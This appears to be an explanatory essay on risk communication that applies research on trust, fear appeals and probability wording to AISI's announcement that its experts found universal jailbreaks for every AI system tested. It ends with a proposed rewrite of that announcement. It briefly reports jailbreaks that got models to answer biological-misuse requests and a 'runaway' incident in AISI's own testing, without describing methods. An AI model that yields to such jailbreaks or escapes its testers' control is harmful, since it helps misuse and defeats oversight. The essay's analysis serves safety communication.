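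The new page misrepresents a large body of research, so it isn't candid. But an honest official could make a similar mistake about AI. No number of tests can exclude every possible jailbreak, just as no number of studies can exclude every possible link. An official who says only "we can't rule it out" leaves readers unable to tell a remote possibility from a likely one. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers want officials to keep uncertainty in proportion to everything else known on the subject, and do not oppose openness about it.

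### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In 1993 Paul Slovic published the best-known evidence that trust is fragile. He gave 103 students 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant near their home and asked how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news changed trust much more than good news did. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

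Slovic offered several reasons for this asymmetry. An accident or a lie is a definite event that makes the news, while a year of safe operation hardly counts as one. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. And people who already distrust a plant's managers tend to avoid contact with them, so they miss evidence that might change their minds.

But the students were predicting their own reactions, and later researchers found that prior opinions explain part of the pattern. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with clear views mostly interpreted the news to fit those views, so good news impressed supporters and bad news impressed opponents. The asymmetry remained among people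 in the middle. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry was much weaker for information about general policies than for news of specific events.

Petersen and colleagues found that bad news about a vaccine increased trust in the authorities, which seems to contradict Slovic's theory that bad news reduces trust. The results are compatible if people judge a product separately from the authority that reports on it. Slovic's bad news was about the conduct of the managers people were being asked to trust, whereas the authorities in Petersen's study gained credit for disclosing bad news about a vaccine.

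The same distinction applies to AISI. The asymmetry could well apply to the incident in AISI's own testing, because that was bad news about AISI itself, whereas a jailbreak is bad news about a company. Hiding the incident could have damaged trust in AISI more than disclosing it, because a concealed failure is the kind of news that Slovic's students expected to destroy their trust.

### A threat with nothing to do about it

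Trust is of little use to people who don't know how to protect themselves. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to a frightening message.

The reader first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can do it (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they try to control the danger. If not, they try to control their fear instead, and may avoid thinking about the threat, play it down or reject the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains.

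By this account, AISI's sentence about universal jailbreaks could leave a worried reader with nothing to do except dismiss it. CISA's warning about Ivanti's gateways gave readers a better option by listing three actions on its first page.

Researchers broadly agree that telling people how to cope with a threat helps, but they disagree about why and by how much. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) concluded that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour most. Their method was open to criticism, and in *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok later accepted only experiments that had varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. In these, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy information helped only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

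The largest of these analyses of efficacy information, Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), supports a weaker version of the model. It combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when they said that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they did not. A warning without this advice therefore seems less useful than one with it, but it doesn't usually backfire.

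The two results may differ because Bigsby and Albarracín included intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Saying that one intends to use sunscreen takes less effort than using it. A rival theory also predicts the milder result. In *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk*, another meta-analysis, de Hoog and colleagues argue that a defensive reaction can help to persuade people, because someone who is alarmed and wants to feel safe has a motive to believe that the recommended action works.

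Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, stresses "especially self-efficacy", the belief that one can carry out the action. Bigsby and Albarracín found no benefit from self-efficacy information, with effects of 0.29 with it and 0.31 without it. They found only one experiment that varied the two kinds separately and measured intentions or behaviour. They mostly compared separate studies, which differ in many other ways, so it would be rash to stop telling people how to carry out an action.

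*When information security depends on font size* reports a computer security experiment with nearly 1,500 participants. A prominent warning with a serious threat produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than a faint warning with a mild threat. That comparison changed prominence and threat together, so it can't separate their effects, and the experiment again measured intention rather than action.

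In all these experiments, people respond to the claim that an action works, whether or not it does, so efficacy information can also give false assurance. For example, the FAA's instructions to 737 MAX pilots met Witte's standards for a well-designed message even though they were untested.

### How people read "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses words such as "likely" in its reports and publishes a table of what they mean. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "unlikely" means below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand these words that way.

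In a 2009 experiment, volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers were consistently too close to 50%: they thought "very likely" events were less likely than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" events more likely. Their answers also varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change. Letting them consult the IPCC's table defining these terms as they read made little difference.

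Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", worked better. Readers' estimates moved towards the intended range, and they distinguished more clearly between the terms. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. But many readers still gave estimates outside the printed range.

The error is a particular problem for safety warnings because readers will worry too much about a failure that officials call "very unlikely" and too little about one they call "very likely".

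David C's phrases about prompt injection, "very possible" and "a good chance", are not on the IPCC's scale, and a reader could reasonably take them to mean anything from 30% to 90%. He could have given his own estimate, labelled as a judgement, such as "at least 80%, in my view". That would look more precise than the evidence behind it, but readers could at least dispute it.

### Warnings about AI

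Experiments on AI have mostly tested warnings that a model may give wrong answers, which is a different problem from a failing safeguard.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They relied less on its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The less personal phrase "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

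General disclaimers did less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems and visual estimation tasks with advice from a language model, and tested three ways to discourage blind reliance, including a disclaimer. The interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

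The difference between these results is plausible, because a warning on one doubtful answer shows the user where to be careful, while a disclaimer on every answer makes good and bad advice look equally suspect. In O'Neill's terms, a disclaimer can reduce trust without making it better placed. AISI's finding has the same drawback because it does not name the models.

Neither team tested an announcement by a government body, or asked whether people who use AI at work change any settings after reading one.

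### What the experiments leave out

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, and 49% of their samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. The person who decides whether a company's chatbot can make payments is probably older, considers the decision as part of their job, and may have a supplier reassuring them. Efficacy information could matter more to such a reader because they can act on it, or less because they already know what to do.

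Kerr and colleagues did not tell participants who had written their messages, so "trust in the producers" meant trust in an unknown source. Real institutions have a history, and a reader who remembers the beef assurances or AISI's runaway test may react quite differently to a candid statement. One message in an online survey also can't reproduce years of such statements, and repetition could lead people to take candour for granted or to stop reading.

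The participants also had no interest in making the safeguard fail. Attackers do, and they can learn from AISI's reports in a way that a virus can't learn from a leaflet about a vaccine's weaknesses. These experiments can help an official decide how to word an admission to the public, but the official needs the evidence from software flaws to decide how much technical detail to include.

### Rewriting one sentence

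AISI said, "We've found universal jailbreaks for every system we've tested." The version below is for organisations that use AI systems and draws on AISI's findings and the NCSC's advice. *N* stands for the number of systems AISI tested, which it has not published.

> We tested *N* AI systems released up to October 2025. For every one, our experts found a method that made it answer many kinds of harmful request. For requests about biological misuse, finding a method took ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on a newer one. Systems released since October 2025 may be stronger or weaker. We recommend that organisations using an AI system do not rely on its refusals alone, and that they use controls outside the model to limit what it can read, send and pay for. These controls will not stop every harmful answer, but they limit the damage an attacker can do.

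This version makes the same claim without the term "universal jailbreak", which most readers would have to look up. The number and the date show what "every" covers. Van der Bles and colleagues found that numbers reduced trust less than vague words did, but they tested ranges around a statistic, so their finding supports this change only indirectly.

The new version measures progress by how long the experts took. It gives two times, ten minutes and seven hours, because readers struggle to judge a number on its own. It keeps the reference to biological misuse, which the government's press release dropped. It leaves out "huge strides" because the two times already show the progress, and because Petersen and colleagues found that vague reassurance gained nothing.

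The sentence about newer systems states the main uncertainty, so readers will have less reason to think AISI was wrong if a later model resists every attack. Similarly, people who had seen a range were better prepared for the disappointing vaccine data. This comparison is an extrapolation, because Stedtnitz and colleagues tested only news that was worse than expected.

The advice has the best experimental support. It tells readers what to do and that doing it helps, the kind of information Bigsby and Albarracín found most useful. According to LISAvienna, Böhm also wants officials to give "a clear recommendation for action" when they communicate uncertainty. Admitting that the controls won't stop every harmful answer might make the advice a little less persuasive. But without that admission, AISI would be replacing one overrated safeguard with another.

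The new version is more than ten times as long as the original, and a journalist may quote only part of it, so the number, the date and the result come first. Kerr and colleagues' balanced vaccine message was also nearly twice as long as the persuasive one (542 words against 289), but readers found that it took only slightly more effort.

AISI could test the rewrite before relying on it by sending each version to a random half of a list of companies and asking a month later whether they had restricted what their AI systems can do. If 10% of companies would add restrictions after reading the original and 15% after reading the rewrite, AISI would need about 680 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
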